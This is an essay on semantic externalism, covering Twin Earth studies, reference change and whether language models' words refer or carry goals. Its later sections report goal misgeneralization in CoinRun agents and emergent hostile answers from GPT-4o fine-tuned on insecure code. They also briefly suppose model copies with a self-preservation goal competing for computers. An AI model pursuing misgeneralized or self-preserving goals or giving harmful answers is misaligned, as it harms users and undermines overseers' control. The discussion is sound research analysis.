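A person's purpose often determines which sense of a word she has in mind, without her thinking about it. Someone who wants to finish a book by Friday means the text, and someone who wants a book to put under a table leg means the object. Tobia and colleagues found a similar effect in another experiment, with 456 people. Some participants read that a university had to supply its students with a certain substance or animal for a science practical. Others read about a town rule, which in the water version banned unapproved home pools of water. People were more willing to say that the Twin Earth liquid was water when the question was whether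 the town's rule covered it. The effect was small, with context accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings.

A caretaker who keeps the tank full for fish might therefore have a goal in the appearance sense, while one who supplies a chemistry class might have hers in the deep sense. Since a caretaker's purpose is part of her psychology, she would keep the same sense after the move if her mind didn't change. If nothing about her determines which sense applies, her goal was already indeterminate on Earth, and Field's treatment of "mass" would apply to it from the start. The indeterminacy would then come from the word she learned rather than from years of contact with two liquids.

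### Forty years on Twin Earth

*Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann, 2022) reports two experiments that tested slow switching directly, each with answers from 200 native English speakers. In pilot studies, people had called a statement true just because the speaker believed it, so every participant first went through training. About a quarter failed the training and did not continue.

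In the first experiment, a group of people from Earth arrives on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says "There is water in the pond." Participants judged whether what she said was literally true or false. The story then continued in one of two ways:

- The group settles down. For forty years they drink the liquid, bathe in it and call it "water." Then Mary comes back to the pond and says the same thing again.
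- Everyone falls into a deep sleep soon after arriving and wakes forty years later, and Mary says the same thing again.

Participants judged her statement a second time. The other experiment had the same structure but was about a man named Peter, who finds a cave full of something that looks like salt. The last column of the table counts only people who had called the first statement false.

| Story | Statement true on arrival | Statement true forty years later | Changed from "false" to "true" |
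|---|---|---|---|
| Water, group awake | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| Water, group asleep | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Salt, group awake | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Salt, group asleep | 12% | 16% | 9% |

The results in the first column support Putnam much more strongly than those of Tobia and colleagues. More than four in five participants said that Mary and Peter were wrong on arrival. But participants could answer only "true" or "false," so anyone who thought the liquid was water in one sense but not another had to choose one answer. The training may also have steered them toward the chemical sense by stressing that a statement can be false even when the speaker has good reason to believe it.

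The sleepers resemble the caretaker who spends ten years frozen and never touches XYZ. Hardly anyone thought that just spending time on the planet changed what the sleepers' words were true of. Many more thought that living with the new substance had this effect. Koch and Wiegmann take this as evidence for Evans and Devitt and against Kripke, on whose account reference should stay the same because nobody in the stories intends to use the words in a new way. The planet is uninhabited, so the settlers can't have picked up a new meaning from the locals.

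Still, most of those who first answered "false" gave the same answer forty years later. Koch and Wiegmann point out that Evans never claimed the change would be complete by then, because the settlers still remember Earth. They repeated the salt story until they had 100 people who saw no change, then asked them whether Peter's statement would ever become true if people went on living there for much longer. Twenty-eight percent said it eventually would. Adding them to those who had already seen a change, Koch and Wiegmann count 61 percent of the answers as favoring Evans and Devitt and 39 percent as favoring Kripke. This narrow majority depends on a question about the distant future that few people can have considered before.

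Answers also varied widely with the question. When asked what "water" meant in the settlers' community, 73 percent said it meant H2O on arrival, but only 21 percent said it meant H2O forty years later. Yet 60 percent still thought Mary was speaking falsely when she used the word for XYZ. In both experiments, about half the participants said that on arrival the word already referred to XYZ, or to both substances, and many of them had just called the statement false. Koch and Wiegmann suggest that these participants were thinking of what the speaker meant to point out, since the training had covered only truth. Many people may also have no settled view about what a word refers to in such a case.

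Only the settlers have forty years to remember, so the experiments do not separate the effect of contact with XYZ from the effect of the traces it leaves. Separating them would take a third story, in which the group lives with the liquid every day but forgets each day overnight, like the caretaker in the strict version of her case. Evans and Devitt gave little reason to expect a change in such a case, and it would be useful to know whether other people agree.

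None of the experiments described here tested judgments about desires. Participants judged whether Mary's statement that there is water in the pond is true, not whether the pond would satisfy her desire for water. If beliefs and desires have to fit together, people who think her statement has become true should also think that XYZ now gives her what she wants. But they might judge desires differently, for instance by giving more weight to what she had in mind when she formed the desire. An experimenter could easily test this by adding a goal like the caretaker's to the story.

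### Do people everywhere agree?

The best-known challenge to philosophers' verdicts is a study of names, *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004). Machery, Mallon and colleagues gave stories modeled on Kripke's Gödel case to undergraduates at Rutgers in New Jersey and at the University of Hong Kong. All the students read the stories in English, though some versions used Chinese names. The Rutgers students were more likely to agree with Kripke that the name refers to its original bearer, and the Hong Kong students were more likely to say that it refers to whoever fits the description associated with it.

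Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood objected in 2011 that the question was ambiguous, and showed that the ambiguity affected Western participants' answers. A later cross-cultural study removed the ambiguity and still found a difference between cultures. The difference therefore seems real, but it lies in how often people give each answer, and people within each group also disagree.

Judgments about water also vary. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, summarize a study that Machery and others ran in ten countries. One story described a liquid that looks, smells and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical structure. Indonesian and Indian participants were less likely than Americans to judge by its chemistry whether it was water. In a second story, about lemons that an explosion turns into something like oranges, the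 same two groups were more likely than Americans to judge the fruit by its underlying nature. So neither group relied on hidden structure consistently more or less than Americans did. More educated participants were more likely to judge the liquid by its chemistry, perhaps because some were repeating what they had learned at school.

Philosophers disagree as well. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covers 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 26 percent of those who answered the question about mental content accepted or leaned toward internalism, or 22 percent if we count only those who chose no other answer. In the 2009 survey, a bare majority favored externalism. These figures are weak evidence about Twin Earth, because a philosopher can be an externalist because of names or perception and still doubt Putnam's claim about 1750.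 Robert Cummins, whom Tobia and colleagues quote, also complained that those who don't share the Twin Earth intuitions are "simply not invited to the games." If he is right, specialists agree partly because people without those intuitions are less likely to become specialists.

### Whether such judgments could settle the matter

A natural objection is that opinion polls can't establish what fixes content, any more than they can establish what water is made of. Some philosophers add that Putnam and Kripke relied on arguments, not intuitions. This is partly true of Putnam, but his arguments about teaching and about gold depend on claims about what speakers would say, and experiments can test those claims.

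A survey answer may also fail to express a judgment about the case. Simon Cullen points out that answers depend on other things too, including what people think the researchers want to know. The pilot participants who confused truth with belief are an example.

Genoveva Martí objects to the kind of question experimenters ask. According to Koch and Wiegmann, she thinks a theory of reference should fit how people use words, regardless of what they think about how reference works. She returns to the experiments on natural kinds in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, also want to test theories against usage, preferably by having participants use the word themselves. Koch and Wiegmann reply that calling a sentence true or false already shows what a speaker takes its words to apply to, and that free responses are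 hard to interpret. This seems a reasonable defense of their question about truth, but not of their questions about reference and meaning.

Another difficulty is that if ordinary speakers defer to experts about what "water" applies to, asking ordinary speakers is the wrong way to find out. Tobia and colleagues tried to address this by giving a story about genetically modified salmon to 193 graduate students, nearly all at elite universities. Their answers depended on context, just as those of online participants did. But most of the students were studying subjects such as economics, politics and sociology, which are not fields people defer to about salmon.

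Mazzuca and colleagues tested more suitable experts, comparing Italian chemists with non-chemists. On average, the chemists estimated the H2O content of various kinds of water at 96 percent, and the non-chemists at 69 percent. But when chemists rated how typical each kind of water was, their ratings closely followed other chemists' ratings of how central it is to human life. Adding estimates of H2O content improved the prediction of typicality only slightly for chemists and not at all for non-chemists. So even the experts do not seem to think of water purely as a chemical. This doesn't show that they would call XYZ "water," since a liquid can be a poor example of water and still be water, and every liquid they rated was an ordinary one from Earth.

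How much people's judgments matter depends partly on which theory of content is correct. If the caretaker's goal gets its content from the function her concept acquired on Earth, most people could be wrong about that content, as most people once were about what the heart does. But on Chalmers's and Lassiter's accounts, what "water" picks out for her depends partly on how she would respond to learning the facts. Two people can then disagree about the caretaker without either being mistaken about their own words. Koch and Wiegmann's participants, though, were judging Mary's word, not their own. Even if they had all agreed, the caretaker could have a different concept from theirs.

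## AI models with fixed weights in a changed world

An AI model can stay closer to the same state from one day to the next than a person can. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on *large language models*, networks whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights, first to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, and then usually to make it give answers people rate highly. Once the developer stops adjusting the weights, the model can keep producing answers with them for years while the world changes.

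Suppose the caretaker retires and her employer puts a model in charge of the tank. Every morning it starts afresh with the instruction "Keep some water in the tank." Software sends it readings from a gauge, and it replies with commands that open or close a valve. One night someone moves the whole installation to Twin Earth. The model's weights are unchanged, but that may not be enough to keep its goal the same.

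### What stays the same

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes currently active attitudes from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, standing attitudes would be in the weights and active ones in the *activations*, the temporary patterns that arise as an input passes through the network. A model with fixed weights could therefore have a standing goal that never changes, even though its activations change with every reading from the gauge.

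But the model at the tank gets its goal from an instruction, which is an input. Many systems also let a model search documents, run other programs and keep notes. In a blog post about their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model itself, to the temporary state of the whole system, or to a loop of tool use that stretches over time. The answer determines whether the system at the tank counts as unchanged.

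| What we count as the system | What is the same every morning | Which caretaker it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Everything | The one who spends ten years frozen |
| The weights and whatever the model is processing | The weights and the instruction | The one who wakes each day in the same state |
| The weights, current processing and a file of notes | The weights and the instruction, but not the notes | The one who forms memories |

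If the model keeps notes, after ten years the file will consist almost entirely of reports about XYZ, such as "Topped up the water, level 80 percent." A duplicate installation on Earth would have an identical file, but its reports would be about H2O. On Evans's theory, XYZ could by then be the dominant source of the first system's information about what it calls "water." But the model rereads its notes every morning, much as Leonard Shelby does in *Memento*. If we treat the file as something the model consults rather than as part of its memory, ten years of notes needn't change what the model's own word "water" refers to.

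### Can a model's words refer?

The model has never touched water, so one might doubt that its word "water" refers to anything. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use the externalist tradition to answer one version of this doubt. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and a man, Luke, who has read only that sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and sends it to a friend. The ants' tracks don't refer to anyone, but Luke has said something about Peano, which is false because Gödel proved the result.

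Luke has no substantive true beliefs about Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he differs from the ants because he picked up a word whose history leads back to Peano. A model that trained on the same sentence picked up the same word. The model receives only strings of symbols, but those strings have histories, and a speaker can use a word to refer to something without knowing the word's history.

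Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that this settles the matter, because the model also has to belong to the community that uses the name and may need some minimal intention to use words as that community does. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, thinks this concession is too large to be a minor qualification. Kripke's chains depend on each new speaker's intention to keep a name's reference, so a model without intentions can't be a link in one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that people can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ignorance about Peano doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary.

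Ostertag also argues that history alone could not determine what "water" refers to. History explains why the word doesn't refer to XYZ, which played no part in the word's history. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present wherever H2O was. This is a version of what Devitt calls the qua-problem. It is a strong objection to the view that reference requires only history, but it is less damaging to the view that models inherit reference from people, because the people who wrote the training text could have done whatever it takes to single out H2O.

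Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a model's words could inherit their reference without the model having any intentions. If a page of a biography falls out of its binding and blows into a broken photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this *derivative* reference. Language models, unlike photocopiers, produce new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald suggest that these can also have derivative meaning, because models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

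They then raise a problem for this account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight," who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have inherited the reference from its training text.

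The reference may come from the people who rated the model's answers, from its designers, from the person who typed the request or from the reader. Of these, Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising source. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* develops a view of this kind, that words can be meaningful because of how readers would understand them. Cappelen and Dever are externalists too, but they think the standard accounts have "crippling anthropocentric biases" and need revising before they apply to AI. Lederman and Mahowald object that a reader would understand a sentence blown into the sand by the wind just as well, even though it means nothing. They suggest that the simpler explanation of "Marion Starlight" is that the model intended the name for Robespierre.

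In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. They grant that the causal story applies to proper names and a few other expressions, but they doubt that the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to anything outside people's minds. A word such as "here" needs a speaker with a location, and it is unclear where a language model is. They hold that, strictly speaking, words don't refer; people refer by using words with certain intentions and a certain picture of the world, and models lack both.

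If Baggio and Murphy are right, the model at the tank never had a goal about H2O to lose, although the employer who wrote its instruction did. If the model's words do refer derivatively, then, like a photocopied biography taken to another planet, they are still about the same thing after the installation moves, because the move doesn't change the text the model was trained on.

This gives the model's words a stable history but not necessarily a definite reference. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because many contributed to its training text, and that this could make its reference indeterminate. The text presumably includes British and American recipes that use "chicory" for different plants. A model's use of the word could therefore be indeterminate from the start, while a person's might become so some years after moving between the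 two countries. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise holds that inherited histories may connect a model's words to earlier human uses while leaving much about their reference undescribed.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output gets its meaning from the intentions of the model's designers rather than from chains of speakers. That makes the model more like Dennett's coin detector. If the model's owners adopted it for a new purpose on Twin Earth, one could argue that its words had acquired a new reference even though its weights had not changed.

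### Does the model want anything?

The photocopied page shows that a word can refer without anybody wanting anything. Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models have desires relies on *interpretationism*, the view that something has beliefs and desires if and only if we can explain its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this view, an apple doesn't want to reach the ground, because gravity explains its fall more accurately and no less simply. But attributing an intention to GPT-4 helps us predict how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take such cases as evidence that models have desires.

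Cappelen and Dever have since gone much further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses their "Whole Hog Thesis", the view that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, want and wonder about things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. The distinction is useful here because a model could represent water without being disposed to do anything about it.

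Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute about minds by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat may have no desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly has the goal of bringing the room to 70 degrees. He thinks we still need such attitudes to explain what AI systems do. We need to know more than which concepts are active in a system, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be part of "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans." We also need to know whether the system has that content as a goal or only as a belief. He would like a "thought logging" system that lists a model's goals and beliefs as they occur.

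Current methods can't yet do this. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a *probe*, to read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output changed from a black piece to a white one, the network's moves suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the activations represent the board. But researchers have to know what is true to train a probe, and Chalmers notes that the method doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

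A probe could not show which liquid the model at the tank represents. Suppose researchers on Earth train a probe to detect the activations that occur when there is water in the tank. On Twin Earth, the gauge sends the same readings, so the same activations occur and the probe still reports water. Chalmers recognizes this problem and suggests three responses. Interpreters could consider the model's surroundings as well as its internal states, settle for narrow content, or use the surroundings where they know them and otherwise use a description such as "the clear liquid around here." That description would predict the model's commands as well as "water" does, but it would make the goal about XYZ on the first morning.

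Chalmers divides theories of content into those based on *information*, or what a state correlates with, and those based on *use*, or what the state leads a system to do. Neither kind settles whether the model's goal is about water or XYZ. According to a common principle about use, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The model opens the valve when the level falls. This fits a goal about water combined with a false belief that water comes through the valve, but it fits a goal about XYZ combined with a true belief about XYZ equally well. Under a theory based on information, what the model's state represents depends on when the correlation has to hold. The state represents water if the correlations during training count, but it represents XYZ as soon as the installation arrives if present correlations count.

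### From the same weights to the same goals

A model with fixed weights will respond to the same input in the same way, apart from any randomness in how it generates text. No human being stays the same in this strong sense. But having the same weights doesn't guarantee having the same goals if any part of a goal's content comes from outside the weights.

The clearest case is a goal that comes from an instruction. Suppose two employers, one on each planet, type "Keep some water in the tank" into copies of the same model. If each copy's goal is to carry out its instruction, one has a goal about H2O and the other about XYZ, although both perform the same computation. The trustee's fund could run into this problem on a single planet. If a model had been given the fund's instruction "protect marriages" thirty years ago, the people giving it would have used "marriage" for couples with vows. If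 the people who type it now use the word for registered couples, the model gets a different goal from the same wording, even with the same weights.

The goal might instead be in the weights, as a standing disposition to keep water in tanks. Coelho Mollo and Millière's (2023) account of the content of such states combines indirect contact with the world and selection. Human writing carries information about the world because the writers live in it. During later training, people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and the training reinforces whatever led to the better answers. An internal state that helped because it carried information about water acquires the function of carrying that information, so it misrepresents when it responds to XYZ.

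If the model isn't trained further on Twin Earth, nothing replaces that function, and its goal is still about water. One complication is that a model can pick up a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as real though temporary learning. If someone shows the model fifty readings in the morning, each labeled with the right amount of XYZ to add, it might have states with a new function until evening and lose them overnight.

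Selection can also act on whole models, a possibility that doesn't arise with the human caretaker. The employer on Twin Earth might try a dozen models, all trained on Earth, and keep the one whose tank stays full. She would then have selected it for its success with XYZ, as the owner of the drinks machine might select a coin detector for accepting balboas. On a theory that ties function to recent selection, her choice could give the model's states a new function without changing its weights.

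Copying also complicates goals with an indexical element. A company might run a thousand copies of a model whose standing goal is to get the best price for "my user." If two copies negotiate over the same car, one for the buyer and one for the seller, only one can achieve its goal. The copies have the same goal on Lewis's way of counting but different goals on Kaplan's. On either count, exact copies can work against each other. If a model had the goal of keeping itself running, its copies might compete for the same computer.

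### Preserving values by copying

The longest-lasting version of the unchanged thinker appears in *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. In the past, founders died and their successors had different ideas, but a digital system doesn't have to age, and its owners can compare copies and repair any that have changed.

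A simple calculation shows how effective this can be. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of a file with a trillion binary digits. Each year, every digit in every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, independently of the rest, and the institution then restores each digit to the value that most copies have. A digit is lost only if at least five copies of it flip in the same year. The chance of losing any digit at all within a million years is then about

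$$\binom{9}{5}\,(10^{-6})^5 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{6} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-10},$$

or one in eight billion. Wars and sabotage would be a greater danger than decay, because they could destroy many copies at once.

This protects the file, but an institution still has to interpret the file in order to follow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose preserving minds as well as documents, so that later systems can consult those minds about situations nobody foresaw. An institution could ask a stored copy of a constitution's author about a new technology, instead of inferring the author's view from the text. If the copy's views started to shift during a long discussion, the institution could discard that copy and start another from the same file.

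Consulting a stored mind is a much better method than interpreting an old text, but the result depends on what the institution tells it. If the institution shows a copy of the caretaker a glass of XYZ without explaining the chemistry, she will say it is water, but if it explains the chemistry, she may say it isn't. Similarly, whether Edwin counts planes as aves depends on whether he first sees one in the air or on the ground, so an institution with a stored copy of him could get either answer, and either would be sincere. Exact copying preserves his disposition to answer in both ways, but it doesn't determine which answer is faithful to what he wanted.

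Deference causes a further difficulty. If the stored mind is the trustee's and she defers to current lawyers about what counts as marriage, every fresh copy will ask what lawyers say now. The institution will have preserved her deference, but the couples she protects will change whenever the lawyers' usage does. Founders who wanted to protect particular couples would do better to describe them without using the word "marriage."

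So exact copying comes closest to preserving narrow content, if narrow content is, as on an account like Chalmers's, how someone ought to judge given full information about the world. That might be enough for many founders, but not for someone who wanted water in the tank and whose stored copy was disposed to apply "water" to whatever liquid she had dealt with most.

If a model's goals and knowledge depend on the same weights, training that adds knowledge may alter the goals too. Freezing all the weights avoids this, but the model's built-in knowledge then becomes more outdated every year. The model can still learn from its inputs, and what it learns may cast doubt on the terms in which its goal is stated.

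### When the agent's own picture of the world changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions using a model of its environment, which he calls its *ontology*. The agent's goal may refer to things in that ontology. If the agent replaces the ontology with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan until it has resolved this "crisis."

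This is almost the reverse of the caretaker's problem, because the surroundings can stay the same while the agent's understanding of them changes. The agent also inevitably notices that something is wrong.

We can illustrate the problem with an agent that distinguishes only two states of the tank, "water" and "no water," and assigns them utilities of 1 and 0. (A utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome.) The agent then learns chemistry, and its new ontology has three states: H2O, XYZ and empty. One way to carry the old goal over is to decide, for each new state $s'$, how far it corresponds to each old state $s$. Let $\phi(s \mid s')$ be the degree of correspondence, with the degrees for each new state adding up to 1. The new utilities are then

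$$U'(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s).$$

H2O corresponds fully to "water" and an empty tank to "no water," so they keep the utilities 1 and 0. The utility of XYZ is the degree $p$ to which it corresponds to "water." If $p$ is 1, the agent accepts either liquid. If $p$ is 0, it regards a tank of XYZ as no better than an empty one. If $p$ is ½, it values a tank of XYZ as much as an even chance of getting H2O or nothing.

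The formula doesn't specify what $p$ should be. If we match states that behave alike, $p$ will be 1, because XYZ moves the gauge and keeps fish alive just as water did. Putnam would object that this turns a goal about water into a goal about anything that resembles it. An agent that agreed with him would match states by their connection to the samples from which it learned the word, so $p$ would be 0 for an agent from Earth. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises and tests some possible ones on examples. But two well-defined procedures could give the agent different goals.

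Setting $p = ½$ would also misrepresent indeterminate content, because it gives the agent a definite preference that it didn't have before. On Field's approach, there would be no fact about whether a tank of XYZ satisfied the goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The model does the same things at the tank on Twin Earth as it did on Earth. In other cases, a move to a new setting leads to behavior that nobody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, contains the classic demonstration. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent learned to play through *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended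 the game.

In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. The experimenters also trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and the failure became less likely as the share of those levels rose.

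Later work repeated the result and varied the training. *CoinRun* (2023) describes training an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It also reports that a different kind of agent, which kept learning in the test levels without any reward information, did pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, found that scattering the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was, even though it had never seen one in the left or middle of a level.

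Training can leave a language model's goals undetermined in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples in which it supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on the same answers didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. So even a complete list of the answers a model learned to give doesn't determine what it will do in other situations.

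The standard CoinRun agent didn't learn anything between training and testing, so it was an unchanged agent in a changed world. Researchers usually say that it had learned the goal of reaching the end of the level. But at least four accounts fit what it did:

| What the agent was after in training | What it was after in the test | Why it missed the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the level | The end of the level | It wasn't after the coin |
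| The coin | The coin | It acted as if the coin were still at the end |
| The coin | The end of the level | The content of its goal changed with the setting |
| Neither one in particular | Neither one in particular | Its habits took it to the end |

If an agent's goal depends only on its dispositions, there is a good argument that the test rules out the third row. Had the experimenters given the same agent a level with a misplaced coin on the last day of training, it would have run past the coin then too, so the test only revealed a disposition the agent already had. Someone who thinks that content depends on present surroundings will accept this account of the agent's dispositions but deny that the goal had to be the same.

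We also can't decide between the first two rows from the behavior alone. Looking inside the agent might help. If researchers found activations that tracked the coin's position, they could alter them, as in the Othello experiment, and see whether the agent changed course. If it didn't, it would be harder to believe that the agent was after the coin and had lost track of it. But the same intervention would give the same result in a training level and a test level, since the weights are the same in both. We could learn a good deal from it about how the agent works without learning whether the content of its goal had changed.

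A theory based on selection implies, surprisingly, that the agent's goal was the coin and that it failed to achieve that goal in the test. In training, the agent reached the coin and the wall together, but only the coin produced reward, so training favored the agent's behavior for getting coins. In the same way, a heart both pumps and thumps, but its function is to pump because it was selected for pumping. On Neander's view, which emphasizes what a system can respond to, the goal might instead be the wall, if the wall guided the agent. The frog example raises the same problem. Supporters of the two views could agree on every weight, every training level and every step the agent took, and still disagree about whether it wanted the coin.
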